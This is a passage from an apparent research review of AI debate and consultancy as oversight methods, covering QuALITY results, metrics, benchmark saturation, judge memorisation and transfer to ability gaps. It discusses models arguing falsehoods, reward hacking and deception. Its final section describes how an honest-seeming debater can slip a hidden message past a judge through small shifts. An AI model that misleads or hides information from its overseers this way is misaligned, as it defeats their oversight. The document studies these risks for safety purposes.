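### Applying it to QuALITY

Published results from the hidden-text experiments allow a rough comparison on the same principle. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer. If p_T and p_F stand for the share of verdicts in favour of the consultant, rather than for probabilities, then

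p_T − p_F = 2 × judge accuracy − 1.

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the difference is 52 points for debate, 8 for consultancy and −4 for no help (these calculations are not in the paper). A consultant arguing for the wrong answer therefore persuaded the judge almost as often as one arguing for the right answer.

The formula also shows that this simple difference ranks the protocols in the same order as judge accuracy when the experimenter assigns each answer half the time. Random assignment already addresses the worst part of the honesty problem. The ASD is most useful where agents choose their own answers, or where a study reports accuracy without separating the two cases. Its logarithmic form can also rank the protocols differently, because it compares the two probabilities as a ratio.

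Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the measure makes the unaided judge a fair baseline even when the agents can see a text that the judge cannot. Their argument is reasonable for comparing which of two training signals rewards honesty more, but the measure does not show whether the reward came from the debaters' reasoning or the passages they quoted.

### Does the agent score difference depend on ability?

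The ASD depends on the judge's ability. The 1.235 for a judge without help comes entirely from that judge's ability at mathematics, and a stronger judge would have raised it with no change in the protocol. In simultaneous debate, the ASD is a restatement of the judge's belief in the right answer, so anything that makes the judge more accurate tends to increase it. Better agents can increase it too, if their skill makes arguments for the right answer more persuasive by a larger margin than arguments for a wrong one.

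To estimate how a protocol will perform as models improve, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare the ASD with an "expected agent score", which they treat as a measure of the agent's capability. In its logarithmic form it is

EAS = q_T log p_T + q_F log p_F,

where q_T and q_F are the chances that the agent argues for the true and the false answer. They assume that an agent leans towards the answer that pays better:

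q_T = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)).

The agent nearly always takes the side with the higher reward when β is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when β is very large. With β set to 1, agents with higher expected scores also had higher ASDs in debate and in the single-argument protocol, but consultancy showed no significant trend. The researchers see this as a sign, but not a guarantee, that debate will keep rewarding honesty as capabilities grow.

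For debate, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because both quantities come from the same judgements. In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, write p for the judge's probability on the right answer. With β = 1, q_T works out as p, so

EAS = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This rises with p whenever p is above one half, and so does the ASD. On any question where the judge leans the right way, the two must increase together, however capable the debaters are. If the agent instead chose sides at random, the EAS would be ½ log(p(1 − p)), which falls as p rises above one half, and the same judgements would suggest the opposite trend. (This derivation is not in the paper. The squared-error version behaves the same way.)

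An independent measure of capability, such as Khan and colleagues' tournament ratings, avoids the problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings as debaters and as judges with their general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. On QuALITY and two other datasets, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat.

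Two other limits apply even if capability is measured well. The agents argue for falsehoods because they are instructed to, and a model that deceived people on its own initiative might choose its lies differently. The ASD is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. If p_T − p_F is 0.6 on 99 questions and −0.6 on the last, the average is still 0.588, although the protocol rewards a lie on one question. In a system that writes software, one such case might be a security flaw that the judge approves. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later studies also examine the worst cases.

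### How calibration scores remove ability

Ren and colleagues' study of calibration includes a score that is mostly independent of ability, which is calibration error measured on its own. The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that depends only on accuracy, and the accuracy term can be the larger of the two. For example, a model that is 80% confident and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.28, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration and 0.24 from the accuracy term.

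Ren and colleagues found that calibration error alone followed accuracy far less closely in all three groups of models they tested:

| Models | Correlation of Brier score with accuracy | Correlation of calibration error with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base models | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Image-recognition models | 98.5% | 15.2% |

Calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, a difference that accuracy alone could not have shown.

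Oversight researchers can't simply copy this solution. They can split a judge's Brier score in the same way, but a judge who answers 50% to every two-option question is perfectly calibrated if each option is correct half the time, and is useless as a supervisor. Calibration error can show whether to rely on a judge's stated confidence, but it leaves out some of what an oversight protocol is supposed to provide, so researchers need to report it alongside accuracy rather than in place of it.

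### What a study should report

Since no formula removes ability, the design of the experiment has to do it. The minimum is to test at least two helpers under at least two protocols, with the same judge and the same questions. Here are invented judge accuracies from such a study:

| | Consultancy | Debate | Effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| Newer model | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
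| Effect of the model | 2 points | 6 points | |

A paper that compared its own 80% with an older study's 68% would claim a 12-point advance. The full table shows that debate added 6 points with the older model and 10 with the newer one, and the rest came from the model. There is no single correct way to divide the 12 points, because the newer model raised scores more under debate than under consultancy, which is itself a useful finding. With only 100 questions, each percentage would have a standard error of four or five points, so the study would also need to report its uncertainty.

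A study should also report the judge's and the helper's unaided scores. If the text is hidden from the judge, the study should also test the judge with the whole text and with only quotations from it.

Results for true and false arguments should appear separately. Kenton and colleagues did something close to this when they let agents choose which answer to defend. Their judges accepted the agent's choice less often in debate than in consultancy. Judges in debate did slightly worse when the choice was right, but debate was less likely to amplify wrong answers. A single accuracy figure would have combined these two effects. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recommends considering this kind of open consultancy as a baseline and testing cases where the judge starts with a wrong belief.

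Testing an oversight method with only one judge is not enough. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The two judges started from almost the same score, so neither the baseline nor one judge's result would have predicted the other's.

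Researchers who use model judges should also store every raw reply and intermediate vote, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) advises. The paper's debate results are only suggestive because of how its software handled replies it could not interpret. The paper tested eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less likely to change their verdict when two answers swapped places, but that stronger judges still needed checking for this bias.

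Judges' time also matters, but none of the scores above measure it. The forum post *scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* argues that the main use of these methods is to reduce the resources oversight requires in cases where people could understand an AI system's action if they investigated for long enough. On that view, a protocol that halves the judge's reading time without changing accuracy is an improvement.

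They would also miss harm that doesn't change the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when accurate statements lead a judge to the right answer, the choice and framing of evidence can influence the judge's other beliefs. To detect this, a study would have to ask judges about more than the question under debate, for instance what they believe about the rest of the story before and after reading the transcript.

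## Is QuALITY still hard enough for these experiments?

QuALITY is now too easy for sandwiching experiments with strong models, because a model that can read the whole story answers about as well as a careful person. It is still hard for a judge who cannot see the story, so it can still be used for debates that hide the text from the judge, as long as the judge did not learn the answers in training. Several recent oversight studies instead use mathematics, programming or puzzles, where strong models still make many mistakes.

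### Where models stand

The leaderboard that Pang and colleagues maintain was last updated in September 2024. Its top entry combines GPT-4o with RAPTOR, a method for selecting passages, and is 10 to 12 points behind people. But GPT-4o scored 91.2% when Laitenberger and colleagues gave it the full text, so much of that gap probably came from the selection of passages. (The leaderboard uses the private test questions and they used the development set, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

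| Reader | All questions | HARD questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 93.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o, full text | 91.2% | Not available |
| GPT-4o with RAPTOR | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-3.5, long-context version | 74.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, full text | 72.9% | Not available |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full text | 70.2% | Not available |
| Qwen3-1.7B, full text | 46.8% | Not available |
| Llama 3.2 1B, full text | 26.0% | Not available |

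The Qwen and Llama results come from *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested only small open models. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 seem to have no published QuALITY scores. They are unlikely to do worse than GPT-4o, but how much better they do is unknown.

GPT-4o's score of 91.2% is already hard to tell apart from a person's. The human score comes from 367 questions, so its 95% interval is about 91% to 96% (this calculation is not in the paper). It is also based on a majority vote, while individual annotators agreed with the answer key 91.2% of the time, the same as GPT-4o.

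Models have improved even faster on GPQA. In early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported that GPT-4 scored below 40% on it. The researchers tried debates on GPQA, but it seemed to them that the debaters knew too little science to argue persuasively, and they recommended trying again with the next generation of models. By May 2026, leading models were succeeding at graduate-level science questions of this kind, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Epoch AI now considers GPQA saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

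### Sandwiching has run out of room

Sandwiching requires a model that is more accurate than the non-experts but less accurate than the experts. On QuALITY, the model still does much better than non-experts who have five minutes per question. But the experts no longer do better than the model, so they cannot reliably identify its mistakes when they check the result.

An answer key doesn't fully solve the problem, because there is little room left for improvement. In 2022, the participants' combined vote reached 86.0% with the assistant's help. GPT-4o alone scores about five points higher, so a participant with a similar assistant would now do well just by accepting its answers. A good oversight method could help only on the few questions the model gets wrong.

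To detect a difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each condition. The model in the 2022 experiment scored 66.9% at best, so about 31 questions would have been enough to separate it from people at 93.5%. Separating GPT-4o from people would take about 2,100, slightly more than the whole development set. (These calculations are not in the papers, and they assume different questions in each condition.) At five minutes per question, one participant would need about 175 hours for a single condition.

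Researchers could restore the gap by using a weaker model such as Qwen3-8B, which scores about 20 points below people. But the results would then apply to a model far less capable than those that most need supervision.

A time-limited experiment can avoid the problem by assigning the helper an answer to argue for, so that the judge gains nothing by trusting the helper blindly. But this is no longer sandwiching, because it tests whether the judge can resist a misleading argument rather than whether non-experts can correct a model's real mistakes.

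### What happens near the top of the scale

Errors in the answer key prevent even a perfect reader from scoring 100%. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for QuALITY. The closest figure is 4%, the share of questions on which the vote went against the writer's answer. But this measures disagreement, and the official answer may have been right in most of those cases.

Suppose that 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, which would be about 63 questions in the development set. A perfect reader would be marked wrong on those questions and score 97%. A model that scored 99% would have to agree with most of the errors. A score that far above 97% would be a reason for suspicion, because the model might share the annotators' misreadings or might have seen the answers in training.

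Chance also matters more when scores are close together. A model that gets 95% of the development set right has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If random error differs from model to model, it reduces a correlation by the factor

√(V / (V + E)),

where V is the variance of the models' true scores and E is the variance of the error. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, half a point of error makes almost no difference. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only half a point, the same error would reduce a correlation of 0.888 to about 0.63. This comes on top of the reduction from comparing models of similar ability. A low correlation between capability and QuALITY scores among today's leading models would therefore not show that reading had become a separate skill. It could simply mean that the test no longer separated them.

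### The hidden-text gap remains

In a hidden-text debate, the debaters have an advantage over the judge because only they can read the story. Better models do not remove this advantage, because even a much better reader would have to guess without the text.

The protocols themselves can approach the ceiling, though. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the GPT-4-Turbo judge's 76% accuracy left plenty of room for improvement, but individual human judges reached 88%. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%. With 47 questions, 98% means one mistake, so a better protocol could score only slightly higher than pooled human judgement on this set.

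The high pooled score also suggests that the answer key is mostly correct. The researchers had kept only questions that every untimed annotator answered correctly and considered unambiguous, and for which the writer's answer matched the official one. This filtering seems to remove most of the bad questions.

Filtering also removes most of the good questions. A judge who has seen a debate about one question on a story has learned something about the others, so the researchers used each story only once with human judges. Combined with the filters, this left 200 usable questions. That is enough to detect a large difference between protocols, but too few to detect the two- or three-point differences between some forms of debate and consultancy in Arnesen and colleagues' study.

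### Does the judge already know the story?

QuALITY's stories and the answers to its training and development questions are freely available online, and oversight experiments normally use those questions because they need an answer key. A model judge might therefore have memorized the story that the experiment withholds from it, or the answer without the story. It doesn't matter if the debaters have memorized the story, because they receive it anyway.

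Researchers can check for this by giving the judge only the question and the options. Khan and colleagues included their "naive" judge partly for this purpose. If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, their accuracy will be a = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the accuracy of pure guessing. Rearranging this gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

The published results without the story are as follows (the values of k are not in the papers):

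| Who answered | Options | Accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2 | 48% | About 0 |
| People | 2 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 26.1% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 32.0% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the stories | 4 | 44.1% to 46.3% | 0.25 to 0.28 |
| DeBERTaV3 after training on questions about other stories | 4 | 43.3% | 0.24 |

The first result is reassuring about the 2024 debates, since GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance. But each new judge needs its own test, because newer models have had more opportunity to learn from the published questions and later work based on them.

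A judge may score above chance without remembering the story. People scored 60%, although they are unlikely to have read obscure science fiction from the 1950s. They probably took hints from the wording of the answers, and with only 24 questions in that test, a few revealing ones could account for much of their margin over chance. The last two rows show this more clearly. Back and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to about 45% by training small add-on modules on the stories, but an older model scored nearly as well by learning how QuALITY's questions tend to be written.

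To separate memory from hints, researchers could run the test twice, adding the story's title and author the second time, as Yang and colleagues did in their memory test. Hints in the wording would help equally in both runs, but a model that can recall the story should score higher when the title and author identify it. This comparison would not catch a model that had memorised the questions themselves or could identify the story from the characters' names.

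Ordinary models may remember little of QuALITY's stories. Pang and colleagues note that NarrativeQA's books and films are usually famous enough to be widely discussed online, while QuALITY's magazine fiction is much less well known. Yang and colleagues found that training on the original texts taught their model far less than training on hundreds of varied restatements. A model may therefore learn little from a story that appears online only a few times.

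If a judge already knows some answers, every protocol looks better than it is and the differences between protocols look smaller. Suppose a judge knows a quarter of the answers and sticks to them regardless of the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy would rise from 76% to 82% under debate and from 54% to 65.5% under consultancy, so debate's advantage would shrink from 22 points to 16.5 (this calculation is not in the paper).

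Researchers could also remove the questions that models can answer without the text. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, had three models attempt all 1,604 of its questions with no source material and dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two of them got right. The models could decline to answer. If they had to guess, the filter would discard many good questions. With QuALITY's four options, at least two of three guessing models would be right on about 16% of questions, and with two options the figure would be 50%.

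### What recent studies use instead

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked for tasks with answers a computer can check, and found that most benchmarks were saturated or had unreliable answer keys. The researchers chose two of the hardest that remained. CodeContests+ has competitive programming problems, and each solution is checked by running it on test cases. ARC-AGI-2 has visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden answer.

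On both tasks, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. Its disadvantage is that it is worse at solving such problems:

| Task | Stronger model alone | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+, 976 problems | 65% to 74% | 52% to 65% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 120 puzzles | 61% to 63% | 13% to 29% |

The ranges cover different pairs of models. The stronger models still failed on more than a quarter of the problems, so a judge has real mistakes to catch. On QuALITY, the experimenter usually has to supply the mistakes by assigning a wrong answer.

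Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They wanted to see whether a model in training would learn to exploit its judge's errors, so they needed problems with objective answers that they could withhold from training. The problems also had to leave room for improvement. The judge solved about 67% of them by itself, and the model they trained began slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

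Kenton and colleagues contrast this with a concurrent study that used MATH, an older and easier set of problems. The model in that study had almost mastered MATH before training began. They believe this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weaker. Researchers who want to keep using QuALITY with strong models may also have to choose whether to limit those models.

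Programming and mathematics are unlike questions about a character's motives, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses questions closer to ordinary disputes about facts. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and the first answer measured prior knowledge. Before the debate, people were right only 41.3% of the time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time. The models already knew more about the topics than the human judges did, so they had much less to learn from a debate.

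Longer texts could preserve more of what makes QuALITY useful. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), a comparison of models on long inputs, includes multiple-choice questions about the plots of novels from ∞Bench, a collection whose examples average about 200,000 tokens, nearly 40 times the length of a QuALITY text. A debater would have far more evidence to search, and a judge could not read it all in a few minutes. But a trustworthy answer key would be expensive if several people had to read every novel carefully, as they did with QuALITY's much shorter texts.

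## Do results from a hidden text apply to oversight of stronger systems?

Results from hidden-text experiments apply only partly to the oversight of stronger systems. They are a reasonable guide when a judge would recognise the decisive evidence once someone pointed it out, but a poor one when the judge lacks the skill to assess it. When researchers gave judges all the information, so that they differed from the debaters only in ability, debate usually still beat consultancy but often did no better than letting the judge answer alone.

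### From a missing text to a missing ability

The judge in a QuALITY debate can't answer reliably because the experimenter has withheld the story. Someone supervising a more capable system may have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether the system is right. To apply the results, researchers have to assume that a protocol that makes up for missing information will also make up for missing ability. Kenton and colleagues questioned this assumption in their 2024 study. They regard the limits on a hidden-text judge as artificial. They expect the gap between people and superhuman systems to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

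A debater can give the judge a missing fact, such as what a character said, by quoting the story, and software can confirm that the quote is in the text. The debater cannot supply a missing skill in the same way. If a debater claims that the third step of a proof does not follow, the judge needs mathematical ability to assess the claim, and text-matching software cannot settle it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that people overseeing much stronger systems may have nothing as convenient as the quotation checker.

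The judge of a QuALITY debate may also be a very good reader. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly when it had the whole story, so it could probably follow most of what a debater showed it. A judge who lacks a skill may see the decisive step and still get it wrong. Kenton and colleagues found this when they read 12 failed debates on PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. A puzzle might say that Fae is a cat, give some rules about cats, and ask whether it follows that Fae is not herbivorous. The judge sees every premise. In 11 of the 12 failures, the judge made a logical error that better evidence would not have prevented, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so a gap in ability didn't cause these failures, but a weaker judge would probably make such errors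 more often.

Zhang and colleagues model how much such errors matter. Their reviewer accepts a claim only after it has passed a series of small checks, and sometimes gets a check wrong. Suppose each check would expose a false claim at least half the time, and the reviewer gets a share e of the checks wrong. After ten checks, the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most (0.5 + e)¹⁰ and a true one with probability at least (1 − e)¹⁰, provided the system always supplies the details requested.

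A reviewer will rarely make a mistake when comparing a quotation with the original. If e is 1%, the reviewer accepts at least 90% of true claims and at most about 0.1% of false ones. If the checks demand a skill the reviewer barely has, and e is 20%, the reviewer is only guaranteed to accept at least 11% of true claims and at most 2.8% of false ones. The numbers in both cases are invented. The second reviewer is still hard to fool but may reject most of the system's good work. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played the reviewer on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, another very difficult test. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

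The experiments also differ from real oversight because, in most of them, the experimenter assigns the wrong answer that a debater or consultant defends. Kenton and colleagues compared this with letting consultants choose which answer to defend. On tasks with a hidden text, the consultant chose the correct answer 88% of the time. Judges were less accurate when the consultant defended a wrong answer it had chosen than when it defended one it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because models choose wrong answers on harder questions, whereas experimenters assign them on easy and hard questions alike.

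Assigned falsehoods may therefore be easier to catch than sincere mistakes. They may also be easier to catch than deliberate deception, because models trained to be honest can argue weakly for wrong answers.

### The first broad comparison

Kenton and colleagues tested whether results from tasks with a hidden text carry over to tasks without one by running the same protocols on both. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as debater and consultant. Four models acted as judges, ranging from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds.

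In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the answer. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These included mathematics, logic, the ordinary version of GPQA and a task that combined text with images.

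Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task. This finding therefore extends beyond hidden texts, but Kenton and colleagues consider it weak support for debate. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A comparison with the judge answering alone is more demanding:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden text | Debate compared with no help, text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
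|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped three of the four judges when the text was hidden, but only GPT-3.5 when nothing was hidden. The GPT-3.5 result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges, which would require a p-value below 0.0125. The Gemini 1.5 Pro results provide little evidence about weaker judges supervising stronger systems, because that model was judging copies of itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most relevant judges, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate gave them a small advantage or none.

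This is the most direct evidence that results from QuALITY may not carry over unchanged to stronger systems. With the same debaters, judges and protocols, most of debate's benefit disappeared when the judge had all the information. The tasks also differed in subject, so the hidden text may not explain the whole change. The two versions of GPQA avoid that problem by using the same questions. But the hidden text in GPQA explains the correct answer, so the debater arguing for the wrong answer has little to quote, which probably makes the hidden-text version unusually easy to judge.

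Every judge did best when it read the hidden text itself. If the judge lacks only information and has time to read, giving it the text is better than holding a debate. A debate is useful when the judge can't read the material, for example because it is too long or too confidential. A debate would also be useful if the judge could read the material but not understand it, but these results are least encouraging for that case.

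Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. The judges may have been better prepared to work alone than to weigh two arguments. Training them to judge might close the gap. Asking them to reason step by step before the verdict either made no significant difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because weak judges paid attention to their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

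The effect of stronger debaters also depended on the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by how often they persuaded the judge in single-round debates. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. With nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied much less. This is probably because a judge without the text relies on the debaters for information, so the quality of what they say matters more. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. This encouraging trend may therefore be partly due to better selection of evidence from a text the judge could not see.

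### Judging answers from a stronger model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, reports larger benefits from debate when nothing is hidden from the judge. The researchers tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's work more accurately. Developers could use those labels as rewards in training. The tasks were programming problems from CodeContests+ and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

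Two copies of the stronger model took part, and neither was assigned an answer to defend. One copy, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. The other, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. The judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. In a simpler condition, which I will call answer-only judging, the judge saw only the problem and the solution.

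The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores (the measure used for R-Judge above), one for right solutions and one for wrong ones:

macro-F1 = ½ (F1 for right solutions + F1 for wrong solutions).

In a hypothetical set where 70% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. But the judge's F1 score is 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so the macro-F1 is only 0.41.

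Debate helped on three of the five pairs of models. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the question themselves, rather than just summarising what the participants said:

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
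| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because consultancy then worked better. On the three successful pairs, debate cut judges' acceptance of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. Accepting fewer wrong solutions matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

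Debate improved on answer-only judging only where the critic was better than an answer-only judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On those pairs, judges who saw the critic's argument scored within 3 points of the critic itself, so the gain was roughly the size of the critic's lead. On the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had essentially no lead, so the judge had nothing to gain from its argument. Those judges also checked less themselves when a critic was present, and reported its disagreement as testimony.

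In all five pairs, the stronger model was better than the judge at solving the problems, but that was not enough. A critic has to be better than the judge at evaluating solutions, and the judge has to be able and willing to check what the critic says.

The successful puzzle pairs show that a judge can lack a skill and still benefit from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, but a critic could point to a place where the proposed grid broke the rule. On programming problems, the critic could give an input that made the program fail. A judge can check such objections without being able to solve the problem, much as it can check a quotation. The results therefore support using debate across gaps in ability when mistakes are hard to find but easy to confirm. They are weaker evidence for using it on research plans or essays, which the researchers did not test and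 where an objection may be as hard to assess as the original work.

The explanation is also provisional. The researchers could not separate the effect of the critic's lead from that of the judge's willingness to check, because they had only five pairs and each had both or neither. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. The researchers recommend measuring the critic's lead before relying on debate, but this requires an answer key. If nobody can check a system's work, a developer would have to assume that a lead measured on easier problems still holds.

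### How wide a gap can debate bridge?

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in general ability widens. They ran debates with many combinations of judge and debater, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The judge wins by choosing the correct answer; otherwise the debaters' side wins. The Elo formula given earlier uses the two ratings to calculate p, the judge's chance of being right.

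They then related each rating, E, to g, the model's general ability as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Their full model has three stages:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is below g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, the model is not capable enough to do the task. Between the two thresholds, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the task rating. Above g₂, further ability does not raise the rating, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Where the data did not show one of the flat stages, a simpler version was chosen using a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters.

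More capable models were better judges on QuALITY but no better at misleading judges as debaters. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, where nothing was hidden from the judge. This gives limited support for applying QuALITY results more widely, because they did not test judges without a debate. On TruthfulQA, a more capable judge may simply know more of the answers, in which case its higher rating is not evidence about debate. Each dataset also contributed only 20 questions.

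To estimate success across a large gap, Engels and colleagues considered a chain of oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step must succeed, so the chance for a chain of n steps is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each added step makes the gaps between steps smaller but adds another opportunity to fail. For a total gap of 400 points, debate had a success rate of 51.7% with the best number of steps.

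Debate's rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. In a single debate, it would correspond to a lead of only about 12 rating points for the judge (my calculation, not the paper's). The rates for the other three games, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites debate's rate as the highest of the four, but random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so the comparison does not favour debate.

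The 51.7% is also a projection, because the models that took part in debates spanned only 274 points of general ability and no experiment included a gap of 400. It extends the fitted lines beyond the data and assumes they never flatten. The debaters' line was already almost flat, so the fitted chance of a correct verdict depends mainly on the judge's capability and hardly at all on how much stronger the debaters are. It would be very good news if this held for far more persuasive systems, but these data are not enough to establish that it does.

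### Judges who expect the system to be right

A judge in a QuALITY debate has little reason to favour either answer at the start, but someone supervising a highly capable system usually knows the system's answer and expects it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people in that position.

In its first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly before the study, it had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

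Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. Someone who had accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.007). When the model's original answer was wrong, participants were right in only 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, or about a fifth of the 192, participants clearly caught the mistake through their own questioning, by drawing out contradictions or piecing together the answer from several replies. The 37.5% and one-fifth figures are this report's calculations.

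Half of the participants first read an argument from the model for each answer, as in a debate without replies. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but they did not improve significantly more between their first and final answers. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made participants more accurate when the model was wrong. They also made participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall. Seeing both sides seems to make people defer less to the model, which helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right.

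In the second study, participants checked a model's long answers by researching them online. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Access to information did not correct their mistakes the way access to the story usually would for a QuALITY judge.

The researchers also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people assisted by a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions in MMLU, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise trusted the model. That strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone even if the person can't catch the model's errors, but it no longer beats the model once the model knows everything the person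 knows. People may also have asked more about harder questions, which could explain the same pattern. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a gain from human help as proof of successful supervision.

### Honest debaters with another aim

A debater can influence the judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which the debater who says it is unsafe is right. That debater could win with many different sets of true evidence, and could choose evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a claim the debate never tests.

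The paper proves a version of this for a formal debate about a long computation. At each of T steps, one debater reports a probability, and an opponent can challenge a report that is too inaccurate. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on a hidden message. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is larger for computations that are more sensitive to errors, the shifts have almost no effect on who wins. But the information they reveal about the message grows at least in proportion to

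h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the initial uncertainty about the message. Many shifts that are individually too small to challenge can therefore add up to a clear signal.

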